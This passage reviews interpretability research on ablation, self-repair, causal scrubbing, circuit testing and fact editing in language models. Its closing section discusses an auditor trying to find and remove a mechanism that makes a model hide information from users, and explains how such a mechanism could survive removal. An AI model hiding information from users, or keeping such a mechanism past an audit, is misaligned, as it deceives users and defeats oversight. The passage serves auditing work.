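The direct effect is what the component itself adds to the answer's score, and the total loss is how far the score falls without it. If a head adds 3 directly but removing it lowers the score by only 2, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair when they removed all three Name Mover Heads from GPT-2 Small. These heads copy the correct name into the answer, but removing them reduced the logit difference by only about 5%. Eight other heads, which the researchers called Backup Name Movers, copied the name more strongly than before. The two Negative Name Movers, which normally lower the name's score, also lowered it less.

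In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in Chinchilla, a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind. When they removed one attention layer, a later one often compensated. They named the effect after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late blocks of neurons also tended to lower the score of the model's top-ranked token, and did so less when that token no longer ranked first. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

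In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues worked out how one of GPT-2 Small's Negative Name Movers behaves on ordinary text. If the model is about to predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's score. They estimated that this behavior accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect.

Copy suppression leads to self-repair without any component taking over. Suppose a Name Mover adds 3 to the score for "Mary", and a suppression head then subtracts 1. If you remove the Name Mover, the suppression head no longer has a prediction of "Mary" to suppress, so it stops subtracting. The score falls by 2, even though the Name Mover contributed 3. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task to this mechanism.

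The smaller number correctly measures the combined effect of the Name Mover and the reaction it provokes, which is 2 in the intact model. It would be a mistake to conclude that the Name Mover writes only 2 into the stream, or that another head acts as a backup that copies names when the Name Mover is removed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from several families of models and measured the effects on ordinary text rather than on one chosen task. Self-repair was common but incomplete, and it varied greatly between prompts. In some cases it overcorrected, so the answer scored higher without a head that had supported it.

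They found that when a head is removed, up to 30% of its direct effect can be restored by a step unrelated to what the head computes, in which the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before the final scores. Suppose the stream is (6, 8), with a length of 10, and the answer's score is the first number divided by the length, or 0.6. If a head supplied 3 of the 6, removing it leaves (3, 8), whose length is about 8.5. The score is then about 0.35 instead of the 0.30 we would expect from subtracting the head's share. Dividing by the smaller length has restored about 0.05 of the expected 0.30 loss.

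Some neurons made up for more of the loss. They normally cancel part of an attention head's output, and cancel less when the head is removed, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. But Rushing and Nanda didn't find one mechanism that explained every case, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

### A removal as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that seem to respond to a removal were already opposing the removed signal in the intact model, and that the removal only reveals this. On this view, the responses have a common explanation, and copy suppression would be one example of a much more general pattern.

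To test the idea, they changed a signal by degrees instead of deleting it. They gave four language models pairs of statements that differed in one detail, so that one was true and the other false, and asked whether each was true. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the difference in score between right and wrong answers. They then set a core neuron's activity to

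$$a = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a_1 - a_2}{2}$$

where *a*₁ is its normal activity on the current statement, *a*₂ is its activity on the other one, and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 nothing changes. At λ = 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite answer.

On this scale, setting a neuron to zero can be an extreme intervention. In the previous section's example, a neuron's activity was 10 for plural subjects and 8 for singular ones. Setting it to zero gives a plural sentence a dose of −9, far past a complete reversal, and a singular sentence a dose of +9.

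At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer. To do this they replaced its activity with its activity on the other statement, which they had run with the core at the same dose, and recorded how much the score fell. They propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

$$\text{contribution} = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The first term doesn't depend on the core, and γ is a fixed coefficient for how strongly the component responds to it. Here is a component with own = −1 and γ = −2:

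| Signal left in the core (λ) | Contribution to the right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −3 |
| 0 (removed) | −1 |
| −1 (reversed) | +1 |

Because γ is −2 in every row, the component opposes whatever the core is signalling, and so supports the right answer when the core signals the wrong one. Someone who saw only the first and last rows might wrongly conclude that the component had changed its behaviour to correct the answer. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

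Researchers tested 81 later components (single neurons, or fixed directions in a layer's output), and 68 responded reliably to the core. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

Two doses can't distinguish a steady response from a switch, so the researchers fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and then ran the models at ½ and −½. For the component in the table, the line predicts −2 at a dose of ½, whereas a switch that hadn't yet flipped would still give −3. The predictions were off by a median of 9% of each component's range and explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is reasonable evidence against abrupt switches but, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, weaker evidence for a straight line, because the new doses lay between the old ones and many smooth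 curves would also have passed this test.

They also compared the direction each core neuron writes with the directions the later components read. Components that were better aligned with the core tended to have larger coefficients (rank correlation 0.73), so the weights give some indication, before any removal, of which components will respond. But alignment can't predict whether a component will oppose or support the core, and it correlates about as well with a component's effect in the intact model as with γ.

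Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, compared with up to 30% in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. The tasks and components differed, so both figures may be right.

Ahmad and colleagues also re-examined the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small. Of the ten heads that their intervention could reach, seven fit the line, and all seven were counterweights. They therefore describe the reported backup as the release of opposition that was already there. This description suits the Negative Name Movers well, but it is more surprising for heads that other researchers had described as backups, and three of the ten heads didn't fit the line.

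The claim that every ablation is a dose is partly true by definition, because any value a researcher substitutes for a neuron's activity lies somewhere on the scale. The claim that responses change linearly with dose is empirical, and it holds only between λ = −1 and λ = 1, with responses levelling off beyond a full reversal. Setting a neuron to zero often produces doses outside the linear range, so the formula may not describe some of the removals it is supposed to explain.

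The evidence is also narrow. Apart from the check in GPT-2, it comes from one true-or-false task, and the researchers chose components whose outputs favoured or suppressed words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie". The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is therefore weak evidence of how common counterweights are elsewhere in a model. Ahmad and colleagues plan to release their code with the final version of the paper, which will make it easier for others to test the formula on other tasks and components.

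## From a measured effect to an account of what a component does

Even if researchers could measure exactly how removing a component changes the rest of a system, they would still have to work out what the component does. Hu and colleagues describe this as the gap between causal relevance and causal role. A component is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour. Its relevance can be clear while its role is still unknown, as with the unmarked box beside the garage door.

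For example, stimulating face-selective cells changes how monkeys perceive faces, so the cells are relevant to face perception. Hu and colleagues point out that this didn't show what the cells compute, and that finding out took explicit models and experiments designed around those models. Le Chang and Doris Tsao (2017) proposed that each cell measures a face along a single direction in a space of facial features. If so, two faces that look quite different should produce the same response in a cell if they differ only along directions the cell doesn't measure. Their recordings confirmed this.

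Hu and colleagues turn this history into a series of questions for anyone studying a neural network. Is a neuron, a feature or a whole circuit the right thing to study? Does the network use the information it carries? What operation does the component perform, and how does that operation depend on those of other components? Would the same account hold for another network trained on the same task? Every answer depends partly on how researchers took their measurements, and they may have to revise an earlier answer in light of a later one. For example, Hu and colleagues cite work in which a language model's algorithm for a task stayed much the same during training while the components that carried it out changed.

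The paper reports no new experiments and doesn't specify how much evidence is needed to answer each question. Its most useful advice is to state the proposed operation and work out what it predicts, including which quantities should stay the same.

### Instructive and permissive components

A newsreader stops talking if the teleprompter fails, and also if the studio lights go out, but only the teleprompter supplies the words. In the terms Otchy and colleagues used for the songbird brain, the teleprompter is instructive and the lights are permissive. Briefly silencing a brain area doesn't show which role it plays, and neither does a permanent lesion, because an animal that recovers might have found another source of information or might never have needed the area's information.

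Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations*, combined the two kinds of silencing in the same animals. They trained 13 mice to lick when they saw a faint striped pattern, then used light to silence the primary visual cortex (V1). For six days they silenced V1 in a third of the trials, and in those trials the mice needed much more contrast to see the pattern. For the next six days they silenced it throughout each session, and the mice largely recovered. They then went back to silencing it in a third of the trials.

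In this last stage, the impairment came back on the first day. The light should no longer have had an effect if V1 were permissive and other areas had adjusted to its absence, or if the mice had permanently relearned the task using other circuits. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is the mouse's default source of information for this task, and that the mouse uses a backup only when V1 has been unavailable for some time.

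Alternatively, other areas may have adjusted during each session and then lost the adjustment overnight. If so, the mice should have performed badly at the start of each session of constant silencing. Quintana and colleagues found that performance in the first fifth of a session was about the same as at the end of the previous one. But a fifth of a session lasted about 11 minutes, so they could have missed an adjustment that took only a minute or two. Also, according to the text, the mice had already recovered on the first full day of constant silencing, but the statistics in a figure caption suggest that they hadn't. Even if V1 is instructive, it might detect the pattern itself or only pass on a signal that another area interprets.

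Artificial networks seem to have permissive components too. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) studied how a small language model closes an angle bracket. The model normally gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. When they removed nearly all of the relevant output from the fourth and last attention layer, the probability fell only to 0.498. Removing one remaining piece of that output, however, essentially destroyed the prediction. They think this piece mostly sets the usual size of the activity that later components receive.

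It is easier to test for a permissive role in a network than in a brain, because researchers can replace a component's activity with its activity on an unrelated input. If the component only keeps other parts in their working range, the network should perform just as well after the replacement.

### Five tests of one attention head

Braun and colleagues' model also has a head that attends mostly to the previous token. Here is how a researcher could go from that observation to a tested account of the head's role.

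The first step is to state the operation. At position *t*, an attention head adds to the residual stream

$$h_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, W x_s$$

where *x*ₛ is what it reads at position *s*, *a*ₜ,ₛ is the share of attention it gives that position, and *W* is a fixed table of weights. The hypothesis is that the head copies information about the previous token, so that

$$h_t = W x_{t-1}$$

This hypothesis also predicts an intermediate quantity, the attention pattern. The head should put all its attention on the previous token, whatever the text is about. Braun and colleagues found that the head gives that token only about 60% of its attention on average. Some of the rest goes to punctuation and line breaks, so the hypothesis is incomplete.

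The researcher can then swap activity between inputs. For example, if a text contains "lamp river" and later ends with "lamp", models often continue it with "river", using induction heads that attend to a word that previously followed "lamp". The researcher replaces the output of the head being studied at "river" with its output from a text that has "stone river" in the same place. If this head passes the identity of the preceding word to later components, the model should become less likely to continue "lamp" with "river". It should also become more likely to continue with "river" if the text ends with "stone" instead. Removing the head could confirm the decrease for "lamp" but not the increase for "stone".

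*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a general theory of when an algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network, which helps make sense of swaps like this. But the researcher still has to guess which part of the network corresponds to which step of the algorithm. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that a researcher who tests the wrong guesses can miss real structure.

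In this case, the guess that one head is responsible may be wrong. Several other heads in the same layer also attend to recent tokens, so a swap in one head might have only a small effect. Braun and colleagues traced this behaviour to two simple pieces of the layer's weights that span several heads. Removing one of the two greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other pieces of the same kind changed attention very little.

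The fourth test replaces the head with a synthetic one that performs only the stated operation. Here that means fixing the attention on the previous token and leaving *W* alone. The researcher compares the model's average prediction error, or loss, in three conditions:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{synthetic}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 3.00 with the real head, 3.20 without it and 3.05 with the synthetic one. The synthetic head then recovers 75% of what the real head contributes. If adding a rule about punctuation lowers the loss to 3.01, the share rises to 95%.

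The researcher could keep adding rules until the synthetic head matched the real one on these texts, and some of those rules would fit only by chance.

The last test is therefore to try the finished account on new inputs, such as computer code, another language or lists of random words. Random words are especially useful because, in ordinary text, grammar means that a head that attends to the nearest adjective, for example, will often attend to the previous token. Passing all five tests doesn't prove that the head works internally like its replacement, but a claim about its role doesn't require that.

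### Causal scrubbing

In 2022 Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turned swapping into a test of a whole hypothesis at once. The researcher draws a diagram of the proposed calculation and says which part of the network performs each step. An algorithm then works back from the output and replaces activity in every way that shouldn't matter under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

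Suppose a network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D outputs whether either check succeeded. The third number and component C are supposed to be irrelevant. When the input is (5, 6, 7), the algorithm can take A's activity from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3. It can take B's activity from any input whose second number is above 3, and C's from any input.

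Redwood Research acknowledges that this tests a weaker claim than the hypothesis makes. The test checks whether a component treats the right inputs alike, so it can't distinguish a component that signals "above 3" from one that signals "3 or below".

A false hypothesis can also make the network look better than it is. In an example from the *Causal scrubbing* appendix, a network is asked for a binary digit that it cannot work out. In easy rounds a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the network guesses. In hard rounds a correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" and scores 0. The false hypothesis is that the network outputs its guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard ones.

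Take a hard round in which the correct answer is 1. The algorithm replaces it with a random round for which the hypothesis also gives 1. Half the time this is an easy round in which the network happened to guess 1, so the network now gets the hard round right. The average scores work out as follows:

| Rounds | Original network | After scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Hard | 0 | 5 |
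| All | 0.25 | 2.63 |

A researcher would probably notice an improvement this large. A smaller one could go unnoticed and offset a real loss elsewhere, so the total would look about right.

Components that cancel out cause a similar problem. In the discussion below the appendix, one reply describes a hypothetical network with three components, two that each add the same signal and one that subtracts it. A hypothesis that mentions only one of the components that add the signal predicts the output perfectly but leaves out the other two components.

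The appendix proposes letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis. If an addition changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the guessing game, the opponent could add that easy and hard rounds aren't interchangeable, which would lower the average from 2.63 back to 0.25. But nobody had worked out how to combine two hypotheses that divide the network in incompatible ways. The appendix also suggests that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation.

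### Letting an adversary choose the removals

Braun and colleagues, whose work comes from the interpretability company Goodfire, built an opponent into the method that produces the explanation. They split each table of weights in their model into simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece detects one pattern *v* in the activity and writes one pattern *u* in response, and Δ is whatever the pieces leave out. A second network estimates which pieces matter for each token. During training, the model's predictions must stay nearly the same when the other pieces are partly or completely switched off, both at random and in combinations that an adversary selects to disrupt the predictions most.

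The model has four layers and 67 million weights. The method used about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 mattered at each position. With all the pieces on and Δ left out, the loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.72. With only the pieces that mattered, it rose to 2.94. The original model had already reached that loss after about 12% of its training, so the increase is larger than it may look.

The adversary improves its choice in steps. Braun and colleagues measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a lot.

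Their clearest example is the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A circuit of six pieces, with everything else off, raises this to 0.895. The circuit is easy to interpret. One path carries the information that "princess" is female, and the other that a pronoun is likely after "lost". But when the adversary chose which of the remaining pieces to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces are enough to produce "her" on their own, but they don't suppress the other parts of the model that would predict something else.

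Braun and colleagues used the adversary to select a circuit that needed 150 pieces and kept the probability at 0.443. They don't claim to understand all 150 pieces.

In the bracket example, removing the second attention layer's relevant output from the intact model cut the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. When the researchers removed the same output from their small circuit, with everything outside the circuit off, the probability stayed at about 1. Someone who tested only the isolated circuit would have wrongly concluded that the second layer's attention didn't matter.

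These are the developer's own results, from one small model. It is also unclear how strong the adversary should be. Braun and colleagues describe a theoretical case in which a strong enough adversary defeats even a reasonable explanation by combining many small, accidental effects of unused pieces. They suggest requiring enough robustness to cover the removals people are likely to make in practice, which is sensible but hard to quantify.

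### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked whether published circuits meet three standards. A circuit should perform as well as the whole model, the model should lose the ability without it, and it should contain nothing unnecessary. They wrote a statistical test for each:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outscore each other on a given input. The researchers allowed a tolerance of 10 percentage points either side of 50%.
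- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the scores of the intact model.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from networks that a program called Tracr had built from written instructions, so the correct circuits were known. One reverses a sequence, and the other calculates the proportion of tokens that are "x". The other four, from trained models, continue repeated text (induction), predict the next variable name in a piece of Python documentation, complete the indirect object sentences, and choose a plausible end date for a war that began in, say, 1973.

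The two built circuits met the standards well. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, but the documentation circuit passed only the minimality test. The indirect object and date circuits, both from GPT-2 Small, passed none of the tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect object circuit and about half of those from the date circuit without making either match the model less closely.

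A circuit that fails these tests can still be useful. The two GPT-2 circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The equivalence test is also a strange measure of similarity, because it counts how often a circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that always scores slightly lower than the model therefore fails, while one that often scores much higher and equally often much lower can pass.

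Passing is weak evidence too, at least on the tests of equivalence and independence. A circuit passes these tests when the data don't show a clear difference, which can happen because there are too few data. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests would miss a real difference.

They also found that removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the indirect object or date circuit. This happened when they replaced the missing activity with activity from a similar sentence, but not when they set it to zero. The damage from a removal was therefore a poor measure of how complete a circuit was. One possible reason for the result is that replacing everything leaves the whole model working on the same wrong sentence, while replacing only the circuit leaves different parts of the model working on different sentences.

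### When the right answer is known

Tracr's networks, like the chip that Jonas and Kording studied, are useful because researchers can check a method's results against how the system is known to work. For example, a program can find the proportion of "x" tokens by marking each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, then averaging the marks. Anyone who analyses the network compiled from this program knows that these steps should be there.

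The tests' success on two such networks shows that a correct circuit can pass them, but not how often a wrong one would too. Braun and colleagues likewise report that earlier versions of their method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models, including some that no single neuron or head contained. That is encouraging, but in their language model the adversary could still use combinations of "unimportant" pieces to destroy the model's predictions.

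Success on built networks may not carry over to trained ones. A compiler gives each step its own place, whereas training can spread a step over many components or put several in one. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the two built circuits did best, followed by the two from small trained models, and the two from GPT-2 did worst. Six circuits are too few to establish a trend, and different people found them in different ways, but we would expect this order if the standards are harder to meet in more realistic networks.

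Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by treating a published circuit as correct. Arthur Conmy and colleagues, for example, judged an automatic method for finding circuits by how many of the published connections it recovered. If half the connections in the date circuit are unnecessary, a method would score lower for correctly leaving them out.

A compromise is to plant a known mechanism in a trained model, as Liu and Chen did with their hidden pathways. This keeps the complexity of a real model, but the checks they tested became unreliable when a pathway kept every neuron within its usual range. A planted mechanism may also be easier or harder to find than one the model learned by itself.

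### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers can also check an explanation by using it to change the model. If they know where a model stores the fact that Paris is in France, that should be the best place to edit that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers.

They located 652 facts by causal tracing, which is the noise-and-restore method that Li and Janson later tried on GPT-2 XL. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back when researchers restore a few neighbouring layers:

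$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

For example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle, and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raises the probability to 0.462, the effect is 0.5. Hase and colleagues then used ROME, a method that changes the weights in one layer, to replace each fact with a false one. They measured success as the increase in the false answer's probability divided by the largest increase possible.

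ROME normally edits layer 6 because tracing pointed to the early and middle layers on average. But across individual facts, the correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Edits achieved an average of 99% of the possible increase at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects the last layer's poorer results. When nearly every edit succeeds, tracing also has little variation to predict, which makes the low correlations less surprising. The more important result may be that editing works almost anywhere. A successful edit at one layer therefore doesn't show that the edited information originates there, just as correcting a reporter's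 mistake at the printing press doesn't show that the mistake began there.

Hase and colleagues tried to find a link between tracing and editing success by changing the editing task. In the version most like tracing, they added noise to the subject and edited the model to give the *correct* answer. Tracing then predicted editing success to some extent, but choosing an early or middle layer every time still worked better. They report similar results with other editing methods, models, datasets and ways of locating facts.

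One possible reply is that tracing is meant to find where information about a fact passes through the model in a normal run, while editing tests where a new signal can override it. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing is a reasonable way to locate information. Tracing may also be too crude, since Li and Janson found much sharper differences between layers without the noise.

The result also weakens the reverse inference, from a successful edit to a location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines this inference. Many researchers have checked that they found the right component by editing it and seeing whether the behaviour changed. Hase and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether the same edit would have worked elsewhere.

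An edit based on understanding a model does not always work better than ordinary training. Braun and colleagues changed one piece of their model so that it completed emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but they had picked a task for which the model seemed to have a few specialised pieces. A small add-on to the same layer, trained on 947 examples, produced the surprised face with fewer side effects. When trained on only 10 examples, the add-on disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but it did not disturb text elsewhere any less.

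### What a safety audit can claim

Suppose an auditor reports that she has found and removed the mechanism that makes a language model hide information from its users. She is making two separate claims, and the same test can't support both.

To show that she has found the mechanism, she would need to say what it computes and predict how the model will behave on conversations she hasn't yet tried. Swapping the mechanism's activity between conversations should make the model hide things it would normally reveal, and reveal things it would normally hide. She should also check that her account still holds when someone else chooses which of the supposedly irrelevant components to switch off. If she has found something like the six-piece circuit for "her", her account could be convincing and still leave out most of what the model uses.

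The claim that she removed the mechanism is harder to support. The model may stop hiding information because she deleted a permissive component, in which case unrelated abilities will probably suffer too. Her edit may override the mechanism's output but leave the mechanism in place, or other components may make up for the loss on some inputs, as in self-repair. To look for these problems, she could have other people try to bring the behaviour back with new prompts. She could also train the model a little more. If it starts hiding information again much sooner than a comparable model first learns to, some of the mechanism probably survived.

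If the behaviour doesn't return, she can report how hard people tried to bring it back and on what kinds of input. This is a weaker claim than saying she removed the mechanism, but it doesn't depend on her explanation being right, and a developer can use it when deciding whether to release the model.
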